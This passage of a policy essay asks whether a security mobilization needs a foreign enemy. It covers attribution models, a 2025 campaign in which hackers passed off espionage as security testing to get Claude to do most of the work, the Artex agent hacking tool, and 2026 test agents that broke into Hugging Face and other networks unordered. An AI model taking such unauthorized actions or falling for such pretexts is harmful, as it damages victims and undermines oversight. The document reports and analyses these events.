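Suppose that *g* is 2, *C* is 6 and *n* is 1. The threshold is 5/8, so the government should make the accusation only if it is more than 62.5% sure that blame would hurt. At 40%, it should keep quiet. Now suppose that newspapers report the story and an outcry raises *n*, the penalty for silence, to 4. The threshold falls to 2/8, or 25%, so the government should make the accusation on the same evidence.

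| Victim's choice | Attacker is vulnerable (40%) | Attacker is not (60%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | +2 | −6 | −2.8 |
| Silence, calm public | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Silence, public outcry | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The table leaves out the damage from the attack itself, which the victim suffers either way.

A knowledgeable victim should always blame a vulnerable attacker. It should blame one that isn't vulnerable only if silence would harm it more than a futile accusation would (if *N* is greater than *c*). Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why Syria didn't at first accuse Israel of bombing its nuclear site, since Syria knew who had done it but could do nothing about it. They explain American behaviour the same way. The United States was restrained after China stole personal data on 21.5 million federal employees, but under growing public pressure it blamed Russia for hacking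 the Democratic Party in 2016, even though President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would have any effect.

A state that blame can't hurt should always attack, and better detective work by the victim won't stop it. An attacker that blame can hurt, facing an unsure victim, should attack only if *k*, its estimate of the chance that the victim knows enough, is below its gain from the attack divided by its loss from blame. If the gain is 3 and the loss 10, it should hold off when *k* is above 30%.

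Edwards and colleagues admit that policymakers would struggle to put numbers on any of this. The model also uses one probability, *v*, for two different doubts, whether the suspect did it and whether blame would hurt the suspect. It leaves out governments that knowingly accuse an innocent state, but it does allow for honest mistakes. A victim that wrongly suspects a rival will blame it under the same conditions as it would a guilty rival. An accident or a third party can therefore ruin peaceful relations between two states, and so could an AI agent that broke into foreign networks on its own.

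The model has no separate term for the money or powers that an accusation wins at home, which are the gains at issue in the claim about mobilization. If we add a term *m* for them, and assume the government gets them whether or not the accusation hurts the attacker, the threshold becomes (*C* − *n* − *m*)/(*g* + *C*). With the calm-public figures and an *m* of 3, it falls from 62.5% to 25%, so a government that wants a bigger security budget needs much less certainty before making an accusation. For a president who wants a trade deal with the suspect, *m* is negative, and at −2 the threshold rises to 87.5%. Two presidents with the same intelligence report could therefore reasonably make opposite choices.

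### How sure the public wants to be

Voters influence how damaging it is for a government to stay silent, so it matters how they react to an accusation that might be wrong. Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler tested this in an experiment with 2,025 Americans, published in 2024. They varied how certain investigators were about who was behind a cyberattack and which country they suspected. Support for economic, diplomatic or military retaliation fell as certainty fell. It fell further when the suspect was an ally, because people gave friendly countries much more benefit of the doubt than rivals. Respondents' party loyalties also affected their answers.

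An American president could therefore accuse China on weaker evidence than he would need to accuse France. The result also means that naming a familiar rival adds less information than it seems to, because many people will already suspect that rival.

Other experiments suggest that cyberattacks provoke people less than physical ones. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were more reluctant to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Shandler and three colleagues showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated television reports of terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for retaliation only when they killed people. Anger explained the link between the attacks and support for retaliation better than fear did, much as in Lambert's experiments on support for wartime presidents.

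These experiments all measured attitudes toward retaliation, not willingness to pay for a new agency or accept new laws, so they are only indirect evidence about mobilization. They suggest that espionage, which normally kills nobody and damages nothing visible, does little to rouse the public, even when the spy is a known rival.

### Criminals and a pipeline

In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and petrol stations across the Southeast ran dry.

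The FBI named DarkSide within three days. President Biden said there was no evidence so far that the Russian government was involved, but that the hackers were in Russia and Moscow had some responsibility to deal with them.

The government still acted quickly. Two days after the shutdown, the transport department relaxed the limits on tanker drivers' hours in 17 states. By the end of the month the Transportation Security Administration, part of the homeland security department, had ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and to appoint a contact officials could reach at any time. Until then it had relied on voluntary guidelines. It used emergency powers to skip the usual consultation, and in July it issued a second order requiring specific protections.

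The Colonial Pipeline response is a difficult case for the claim that regulators lead when there is no foreign state to blame. A homeland-security body led the response to a threat from criminals, using emergency powers. But its orders applied to American companies, mostly ones that had been or might be victims, and came with little new money. The response therefore looks like regulation by a security agency, and it is only weak evidence against the literal claim that mobilization needs a foreign adversary.

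The pipeline orders did not depend on Russia's guilt, although a defender of the claim could say that Russia was always on people's minds. Biden did raise the matter with Vladimir Putin in Geneva that June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits. But the queues at petrol stations were reason enough for the orders. They would also have been reason enough if a software fault had shut the pipeline, although officials might then have written rules on maintenance rather than hacking.

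### A company names China

Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign in mid-September and announced it two months later. It called the hackers GTG-1002. They had persuaded Claude that it was helping with legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. According to *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*, an Associated Press article in The Independent, the operation was modest in scope and succeeded in only a small number of cases.

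Anthropic was sure that the hackers had used its own, American model. Its view that China sponsored them was a judgement, made "with high confidence". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised the company's openness when he spoke to Fox Business, but asked how it had concluded that the hackers worked for China. Outsiders could check little because only Anthropic could see the accounts. Anthropic also stood to benefit from the finding, since a victim of foreign spies looks better than a company whose product broke into other people's networks. The finding may still be right, but a government wanting to act on it would have had to repeat the investigation or take the company's word.

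Congress responded with letters and a hearing. In late November the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear at its hearing on 17 December. The company sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. No new agency, appropriation or law followed in the next few weeks.

The White House was moving in the other direction. Its National Security Strategy, released in early December, ranked drug trafficking and illegal immigration as the main threats and played down the security challenge from China, according to The Cipher Brief's *2025* (2025). Trump's first strategy, eight years earlier, had named China and Russia as challengers to American power. On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some of its more advanced AI chips to approved customers in China. Officials had presumably prepared both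 decisions before Anthropic's announcement, which evidently didn't change them.

### Artex

Artex is a program that uses AI agents to look for weak points in computer networks and exploit them. A Chinese engineer published it in July 2026 for companies to test their own defences. The *Wall Street Journal* identified him as Li Puhua, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). He withdrew the program on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then it had been copied more than 12,000 times. Li denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

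The program has no AI model of its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) explains that users connect it to an American model, such as Claude or OpenAI's GPT, or a Chinese one, such as DeepSeek. The FBI found Chinese models most often on the attackers' machines. It attributed this to their ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards, which would appeal equally to a thief in any country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless told a television interviewer that AI attacks were all coming from Chinese models.

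iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives an idea of who was using it. South Korean police arrested seven members of a gang that had robbed more than 90 organizations of about 8.2 million records, mostly with Artex. A Chinese-speaking attacker used it together with Claude against three South Korean banks. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group had used it against more than 200 organizations in 14 countries. Microsoft was also tracking a group of financial criminals based in Cambodia.

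The clearest attribution to a state concerned an October intrusion through ConnectWise, a company that provides backup services. Microsoft blamed a group it calls Storm-0940 and described it as "a China-state aligned actor", which does not necessarily mean that the Chinese government ordered the attack. The intruders tried to gain access to more than 2,250 customers, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), though several outlets reported that number as successful intrusions. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 successful intrusions.

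Press reports also differed on what Amazon was confident about. Amazon had recorded Artex agents attacking decoy systems that it runs to observe hackers. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Amazon had "moderate confidence" that the activity came from several groups linked to China. IBTimes UK reported that Amazon had moderate confidence that Artex was involved at all. The first claim is about who was behind the attacks and the second is about which tool they used, so people who read only one of the articles could get different ideas of what Amazon knew about China.

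American agencies avoided naming a state. The FBI issued its alert on 13 November. When it publicized the warning four days later, it referred to "cybercriminals and state-aligned hackers", according to Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). On 30 November the federal cybersecurity agency warned, also without mentioning a country, that it had dealt with numerous incidents involving such tools in federal departments, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. This made sense for agencies that wanted network owners to protect themselves, because the protective measures were the same whoever was attacking.

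On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that US officials were increasingly confident that hackers linked to China had broken into systems at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The CIA system was unclassified and used for analysing public information. The FBI system was the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use. India TV's *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool* reports that investigators hadn't yet established whether the hackers had obtained anything sensitive or had only been probing. None of the three agencies had publicly named a culprit. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* notes that specialists thought it unusual for so many intrusions to come at once. They suspected that AI was making entry easier.

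Officials who speak anonymously to a newspaper get some of the benefits of an accusation with few of the drawbacks. They can warn the public and put pressure on their superiors, and the government can still say it has accused nobody. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, still responded, calling the allegations "politically motivated disinformation".

| | Claude campaign, 2025 | Artex intrusions, 2026 |
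|---|---|---|
| Model or tool | An American company's model, on its own service | A Chinese engineer's program, with a model of the user's choice |
| Operators | Hackers posing as security testers | Spies, gangs and other criminals |
| Suspected sponsor | The Chinese state | China in some cases, nobody in others |
| Who named China | Anthropic | Microsoft and other companies for some campaigns; anonymous officials for the break-ins at federal agencies |
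| Formal US accusation | None known | None by 4 December |

### The president's part

Trump said "We spy on China, they spy on us" fifteen days before the December story, though many reports presented the remark as his response to it. It is therefore not evidence of how he reacted to the attribution. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'* dates it to 19 November, in a Fox News interview in Shenzhen a few hours before he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. When the interviewer asked whether he would ask China to stop, he said that China would ask him to stop, and that he didn't know if he would. Webb (2026), in *Ai-powered Cyber Espionage In China*, reports that he called the FBI breach "not good", but this is a single report on a minor news site.

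The remark does show his settled view. He had said much the same to CBS in early November 2025, before Anthropic's announcement, as Inquisitr's *Trump Drops Bombshell Confession on China Spying During Three Day Visit* (2026) recalls. In May 2026 he raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi in private and then told reporters, "what they do, we do too". Latin Times' *Trump Acknowledges U.S. Cyber Operations Against China* adds that the White House had reportedly told agencies to avoid unnecessary confrontation with Beijing before that summit. Even so, in the preceding weeks different parts of the administration had sanctioned Chinese firms for helping Iran and accused China of copying American AI models on an industrial scale.

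In terms of the blame game, Trump saw little to gain from accusing a country he was negotiating with. By saying that both countries spied, he also gave up the argument that China had broken a rule, which would have made retaliation legitimate. Edwards and colleagues would expect a government in that position to tolerate the attacks unless the public became angry, and there was little sign of public anger.

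The effect of the president's attitude is hard to separate from that of the modest harm these intrusions did. An earlier Russian operation helps, because two presidents dealt with it. In December 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had got into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies by tampering with software from the firm SolarWinds. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said it was pretty clearly the Russians. Trump, then in the last weeks of his first term, played the affair down and suggested it might have been China. In April 2021 Biden formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, expelled ten diplomats and imposed sanctions. In May he signed an order that tightened security across federal networks and set up a board to review major cyber incidents. Investigators knew more by April than in December, but Russia was the main suspect throughout.

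SolarWinds is also a test that a defender of the claim would want, since it involved espionage by a hostile state and ended in a formal accusation. Biden's response was larger than the response to the Claude campaign, or to the Artex break-ins in the first days after the *New York Times* report, but much smaller than the response to Sputnik. Congress had already voted $650 million for the federal cybersecurity agency in March, a month before the formal accusation, though officials had been pointing to Russia since January. So even a sincere accusation against a foreign state by the president himself didn't lead to a large mobilization.

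In the two AI cases, a company or an anonymous official named China, and the president chose not to pursue the accusation. He had the legal means to act, including emergency economic powers and cyber sanctions. Either case could have been a starting point for mobilizing the country against China, but a president who wanted a bargain with China had good reason not to pursue them.

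## AI events with no foreign author: the 2026 incidents and the American response

In the summer of 2026, American companies admitted that AI agents they were testing had carried out break-ins no person had ordered. If a security mobilization needs a foreign adversary, these admissions should have led to inquiries and perhaps new rules, but not to a mobilization.

### Who attacked Hugging Face

By the time Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It knew that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that a system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it didn't know whose agents they were. Hugging Face therefore reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as companies usually do after a crime.

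The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote the following week that the company had thought the attack might come from a frontier developer because it was so sophisticated. He had left this suspicion out of the disclosure. Analysts have often treated great skill as a sign of a state, since few others had the resources for it. If a company's test can now produce an attack as skilled as an intelligence service's, skill is weaker evidence of which of the two was responsible.

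China came up before anyone outside OpenAI knew the culprit, but as a competitor. After American services refused to help analyse the attack, Hugging Face, the victim, used GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. This was China's only known part in the affair. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, argued that this showed the United States was only handicapping itself by limiting what American models could do, according to Fortune (2026).

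On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had done it during an internal test. This admission is stronger evidence than Anthropic's 2025 finding about China, because it was against OpenAI's interest and OpenAI could draw on its own records. No government had to identify who was responsible or decide whether to announce it.

OpenAI might not have made the connection without Hugging Face's help. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that the company did not know what had happened until the attack was over, and that it reportedly learned of it from Hugging Face's post. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), by two analysts at the Washington security think tank, reached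 a similar view from the public evidence. If these accounts are right, the case would have taken longer to solve had Hugging Face been more secretive.

Lin's three questions about a cyberattack have unusual answers here: the machines were OpenAI's, nobody was at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible was disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) describes the dispute. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that talk of an AI acting on its own deflected some criticism from the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent had carried out the hack by itself.

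Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which left no obvious criminal in the incident Hugging Face had reported to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the report.

Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Google and Meta made similar disclosures.

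### What the White House had set up in June

The government had begun involving security agencies in AI before any of this became public. Under Trump's executive order of 2 June, developers may give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. SOFX, a military news service, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, runs classified tests to decide which models the order covers. The Treasury leads a clearing house that coordinates the search for software flaws and the release of fixes.

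An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for reviews. Trump refused to sign it, telling reporters that "We’re leading China, we’re leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Breaking Defense, 2026). The rivalry with China thus helped justify giving the NSA a role, but it was also the president's argument for keeping the reviews short.

Semafor reported that OpenAI received a White House request that month to offer its next model only to users whom the government had approved. Trump also signed a memorandum on the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the rules on autonomous weapons. By July, security bodies were already involved in AI policy, so a domestic accident could not be what brought them in.

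The June order would probably not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the order concerns models that a company is about to release. OpenAI later said the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and CNAS pointed out that the government had no oversight of models that companies use only internally.

### Congress reacts first

The White House's first response was modest. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure, and an official said he was monitoring the situation, according to The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI’s ‘rogue’ AI incident*. The administration's attention was partly on Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the administration accused Moonshot that week of using the output of American models to train its own.

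Members of Congress acted more quickly. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require large developers to have the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models. It would also let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so if a model did something dangerous that its developer hadn't intended.

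The sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, points this out and also describes how few incidents the bill would require companies to report. Reportable incidents include ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage and a loss of control, but only when these happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke in, so the company could argue that the bill would not have required it to report the incident its sponsors cite.

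Other proposals were pending. Moran had introduced a bill on mandatory incident reporting on 25 June. Before OpenAI's admission, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the NSA for testing, and he later said the incident showed why this was needed. Another bill would have the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according to a Reuters article reposted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

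Unlike Sputnik, the shock had no hostile state behind it, but legislators still had several ready-made plans in July 2026. Two of them gave the main job to the Department of Homeland Security or the NSA. None is known to have become law by early December.

In August officials finished the framework for the reviews that Trump had ordered in June. They briefed invited companies in a closed meeting and kept the text private. Hours after the meeting, OpenAI reported two more security breaches, according to Semafor. In early September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

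An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it, though it may have given the investigators more to ask about.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

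On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

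Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other senior members: FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who directs the office that manages the federal civil service. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

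The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to report to the president. Hindustan Times says the report will cover risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of too much regulation. Under the charter, the force will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth is also a member, and Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

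*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members agreed at the meeting to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, and that they discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of the accord. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. The force's first case involved no foreign state, but a model that Anthropic was testing, which had submitted visa applications. In the week of the meeting, the leaders warned companies against notifying the government late and against failing to take responsibility for incidents.

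Democrats in Congress were sceptical. Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would be a public-relations exercise. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, was more hopeful in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He thought self-regulation could work, but only if the companies cooperated with the government and others.

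CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency in the homeland security department, was missing from the White House's AI task force. It helps power companies, banks and water utilities defend their networks. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that some experts thought the force could struggle to work with such companies without the agency.

The government's main centre for testing AI models was in a weak position too. CNAS put its budget at about $10 million a year, against roughly $88 million for its British counterpart, and cited independent proposals to raise it to between $59 million and $100 million. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that in the autumn the White House asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*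 (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House was gaining control of the government's experts but, as far as is known, was not funding more of them.

### Incident reporting and what came next

The task force met again on 12 November to discuss how to get companies in critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Such standards were clearly needed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that AI companies had often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

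The members also discussed how to let banks and energy companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats already provides much of that protection, but it was due to expire in December. The government's statement did not make clear whether the new protection would replace or extend the old law, which sectors would have to report, or whether reporting would be compulsory, according to Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos* (2026).

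In late November, on Trump's instructions, the administration announced a wider effort to modernize federal systems and protect critical infrastructure. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) appeared less than two weeks after the FBI's alert about Artex, so the effort may have been a response more to foreign hackers and criminals than to runaway agents. From mid-November on, it is hard to tell responses to the two threats apart, because patching a utility's network protects it against both.

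On 3 December officials met the companies behind the accord and agreed on deadlines. By the end of the year each company was to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 the companies were to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports these terms and mentions no penalty for missing a deadline.

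### Regulation or mobilization?

The table sorts the main steps by who runs them, what they cost and whether they bind anyone.

| Step | Who runs it | New public money | Does it bind companies? | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing of the technology adviser, July | White House | None | No | Neither |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | Homeland security department, if it passes | None so far | It would | Proposed regulation by a security body |
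| Hawley's investigation, September | A senator | None known | Not by itself | Regulatory |
| FTC inquiry, confirmed 30 September | Civilian regulator | None known | The FTC can demand documents | Regulatory |
| White House accord, 29 September | The companies, with officials watching | None known | No | Voluntary self-regulation |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Director of national intelligence | None known | No | Organization of a mobilization, without its money or powers |
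| Incident-reporting system, October onward | Defence undersecretary | None known | Undecided | Regulatory in aim, with a security body in charge |
| Infrastructure effort, late November | White House and federal agencies | Not clear | Not clear | Possibly the start of a mobilization |

The FTC inquiry is the only step that already has legal authority behind it, and the break-in did not cause it. Congress had not given the president any new power, and the force can only make recommendations. Someone who defines "mobilization" strictly, as money and powers, would say there was none.

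Seventy-five days after OpenAI's admission, the president put Clayton, the head of the intelligence agencies, in charge of coordinating AI policy, with a defence undersecretary as one of his deputies. This counts against the version of the claim in which regulators lead when there is no foreign state to blame, but less than the titles suggest. Two of the four leaders come from civilian agencies, and Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. He has cited the way the commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a model for AI. He may have got the job because Trump trusts him, in which case his office matters less than it appears to.

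Three Mile Island is the closest historical parallel, since it also led to a panel that would report and an industry promise to police itself. But the nuclear industry set up a single body to inspect every plant, whereas under the accord each AI company hires its own auditor. Carter's commission was also free to criticize the regulator, while the Super Intelligence Force consists largely of the officials whose policies it would have to judge. Ferguson helps lead the force, which oversees a voluntary pledge, while his own agency investigates companies that signed it.

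### Other reasons for acting in the autumn

The accord, the force and its charter all came between 29 September and 15 October, after several other things had happened. If the Hugging Face break-in had been the main cause of the White House's actions, one would expect them to have come in July or August.

The first was the growing number of incidents. A single break-in might be bad luck, but several companies had now admitted to similar ones, and many of the admissions came late. This explains well why the force began with a reporting system and a warning about delay, but less well why the intelligence director should run it, since a regulator could collect reports just as easily.

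Leading developers had also asked for restraint. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The accord, which followed seventeen days later, included outside checks but left out coordination on pace. This sequence fits Digital Spirits' suggestion that an incident gets attention when somebody with authority stresses it, since the president acted soon after the people who build the systems had said they were worried. It also helps explain the accord's mild terms, because the White House was turning part of what the companies had volunteered into a pledge.

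Congressional elections took place on 3 November, five weeks after the accord. Large majorities of Americans wanted companies to disclose safety tests, and a voluntary pledge was an easy way to show concern. Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* reported that the Democrats won control of both houses, with at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats while some races were still undecided. If the election had been the only motive, the work should have slackened afterwards, but the force met again nine days after the vote, and officials were still setting dates with the companies in December. However, the result also created a new reason to continue, because Democratic committee chairmen could open investigations from January, and a company with an auditor already in place would have a better answer for them.

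But on 25 September, after the summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the American and Chinese governments to discuss AI incidents, and a regular dialogue on the technology. Having just agreed to treat such incidents partly as a shared problem, the American government has little reason to present a domestic accident as China's doing. The channel is also useful when there is no adversary. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese network, or the reverse, a telephone call could prevent the kind of mistaken accusation that Edwards and colleagues' model allows for.

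Nobody can separate these causes cleanly, because they all fell within a few weeks. The incidents and the companies' warnings seem to best explain the content of the response, and the approaching election is the most likely explanation for its timing. None of the four causes involved a new hostile act by a foreign state, though China still mattered in the background as a competitor. When Trump announced the force, he said it would ensure that America continued to lead the world, but he named no rival.

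### A foreign company that is not an enemy

In one incident, an American company's AI agent opened files on an Australian government health portal. To Australians the responsible party was foreign, but it was not an adversary, because the United States has been their ally by treaty since 1951. In the espionage cases, the responsible party was both foreign and hostile.

If an Australian company's AI agent had opened files on an American health portal, the president could in principle have used emergency economic powers against the company, just as he could against a rival country's. He could not have used the technology supply-chain rules, because Australia is not a listed adversary. Part of the advantage that officials get from a foreign culprit therefore comes from its being foreign, whether or not its country is an adversary.

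Australia has had a worse case. In 2022 criminals stole the records of about 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, a health insurer. The federal police said the culprits were in Russia. Within weeks the government set up a standing operation of about 100 officers from the police and the country's signals intelligence agency to go after such hackers. In January 2024 it used its cyber sanctions for the first time, against a Russian man it held responsible. It did not accuse the Russian state of the theft.

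The two Australian cases suggest which measures suit an ally's company, though they aren't closely comparable, because the Medibank thieves took millions of records and meant to profit from them. Police and spies are useful against people who hide from the law in a hostile country. An American AI company has a known address, lawyers and customers in Australia, and a government that would prefer it to behave well, so the Australian government can ask questions, impose conditions and, if necessary, go to court. Diplomats could help too, but they would be discussing a company's mistake with a friendly government.

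### Whether the prediction held

The claim "no enemy, no mobilization" held in the narrow sense. After a series of break-ins by American companies' AI agents, the United States created no agency, passed no emergency law, and is not known to have appropriated any significant new money. Instead, it investigated, took promises from companies, and formed a task force to write a report.

The lack of a mobilization after the 2026 incidents is weak support for the claim that an event without a foreign adversary never leads to one, because the incidents did so little harm that a mobilization was unlikely anyway. Suppose someone thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is false, the chance of mobilization after a break-in as limited as this one might still be only one in ten, so seeing none should raise that person's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 53%. If an accident killed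 hundreds of people, that chance might be seven in ten, and seeing no mobilization would raise the person's confidence from 50% to about 77%.

Washington held a hearing after Anthropic blamed a Chinese state group in 2025. The response was larger after OpenAI blamed its own agents in 2026: Washington held inquiries, introduced bills, obtained an accord and created the Super Intelligence Force. The two events are not closely comparable, because people were more worried about AI in 2026 and the companies kept adding to the list of incidents. Still, if an adversary always enlarged the response, the 2025 response should have been the larger one.

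A defender of the view that a security mobilization needs a foreign adversary can reasonably reply that rivalry with China had already drawn the security agencies into AI, and that a domestic accident merely gave them another job. The NSA was testing models, and the White House was controlling who could use some of them, before the Hugging Face break-in. Trump had also talked about the lead over China while shaping the June order. The dates support the first claim, but the second is weaker, because the June order was about testing models before release, while the work that began in October was about companies losing control of their own systems and telling nobody. Officials could have given that work to the Commerce Department's testing centre, but they gave it to an undersecretary of defence at a time when no one was claiming that a foreign state had caused the incidents.

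## Whether an AI system can itself be the enemy

In October 2026 the White House gave security officials a problem that no foreign state had caused. Perhaps they did not need one to blame because the AI system itself was the enemy. If so, mobilization does not require a foreign adversary, though people may still mobilize only against an enemy of some kind.

### A threat from outside the world

Ronald Reagan gave the proposal its best-known form. On 21 September 1987 he told the United Nations General Assembly how quickly the world's differences "would vanish if we were facing an alien threat" (Reagan Library, 1987). In December 1985 he had said that he put the idea privately to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev (Reagan Foundation, 1985). Reagan applied the idea to existing dangers. He told the UN that war was an alien force already among them, and in Chicago in May 1988 he described nuclear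 weapons as the present equivalent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan’s Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens*.

The rest of the 1987 speech shows how rivals deal with a shared danger when there is no alien threat. Reagan pressed the Soviet Union to set a date for leaving Afghanistan and accused Nicaragua's government of betraying its own revolution. He also announced that Washington and Moscow had agreed in principle to eliminate an entire class of nuclear missiles, and they signed the treaty that December. The two enemies could make this bargain without a third party because each gave up missiles in return for the other doing the same.

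A closer test of Reagan's idea came between 1941 and 1945, when the United States and the Soviet Union were both fighting Nazi Germany. They coordinated their campaigns, and American factories supplied the Soviet army. But the United States hid its atomic bomb project from the Soviets, whose spies found out anyway, and the alliance fell apart within a few years of the German surrender. Having a common enemy led the two countries to fight together, but they still did not trust each other with the most dangerous technology of the time.

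An AI system would probably unite rivals less well than Germany did because, unlike aliens, it has a developer based in a particular country. When it breaks into another country's networks, officials there can reasonably wonder whether the developer's government sent it.

### What Schmitt meant by an enemy

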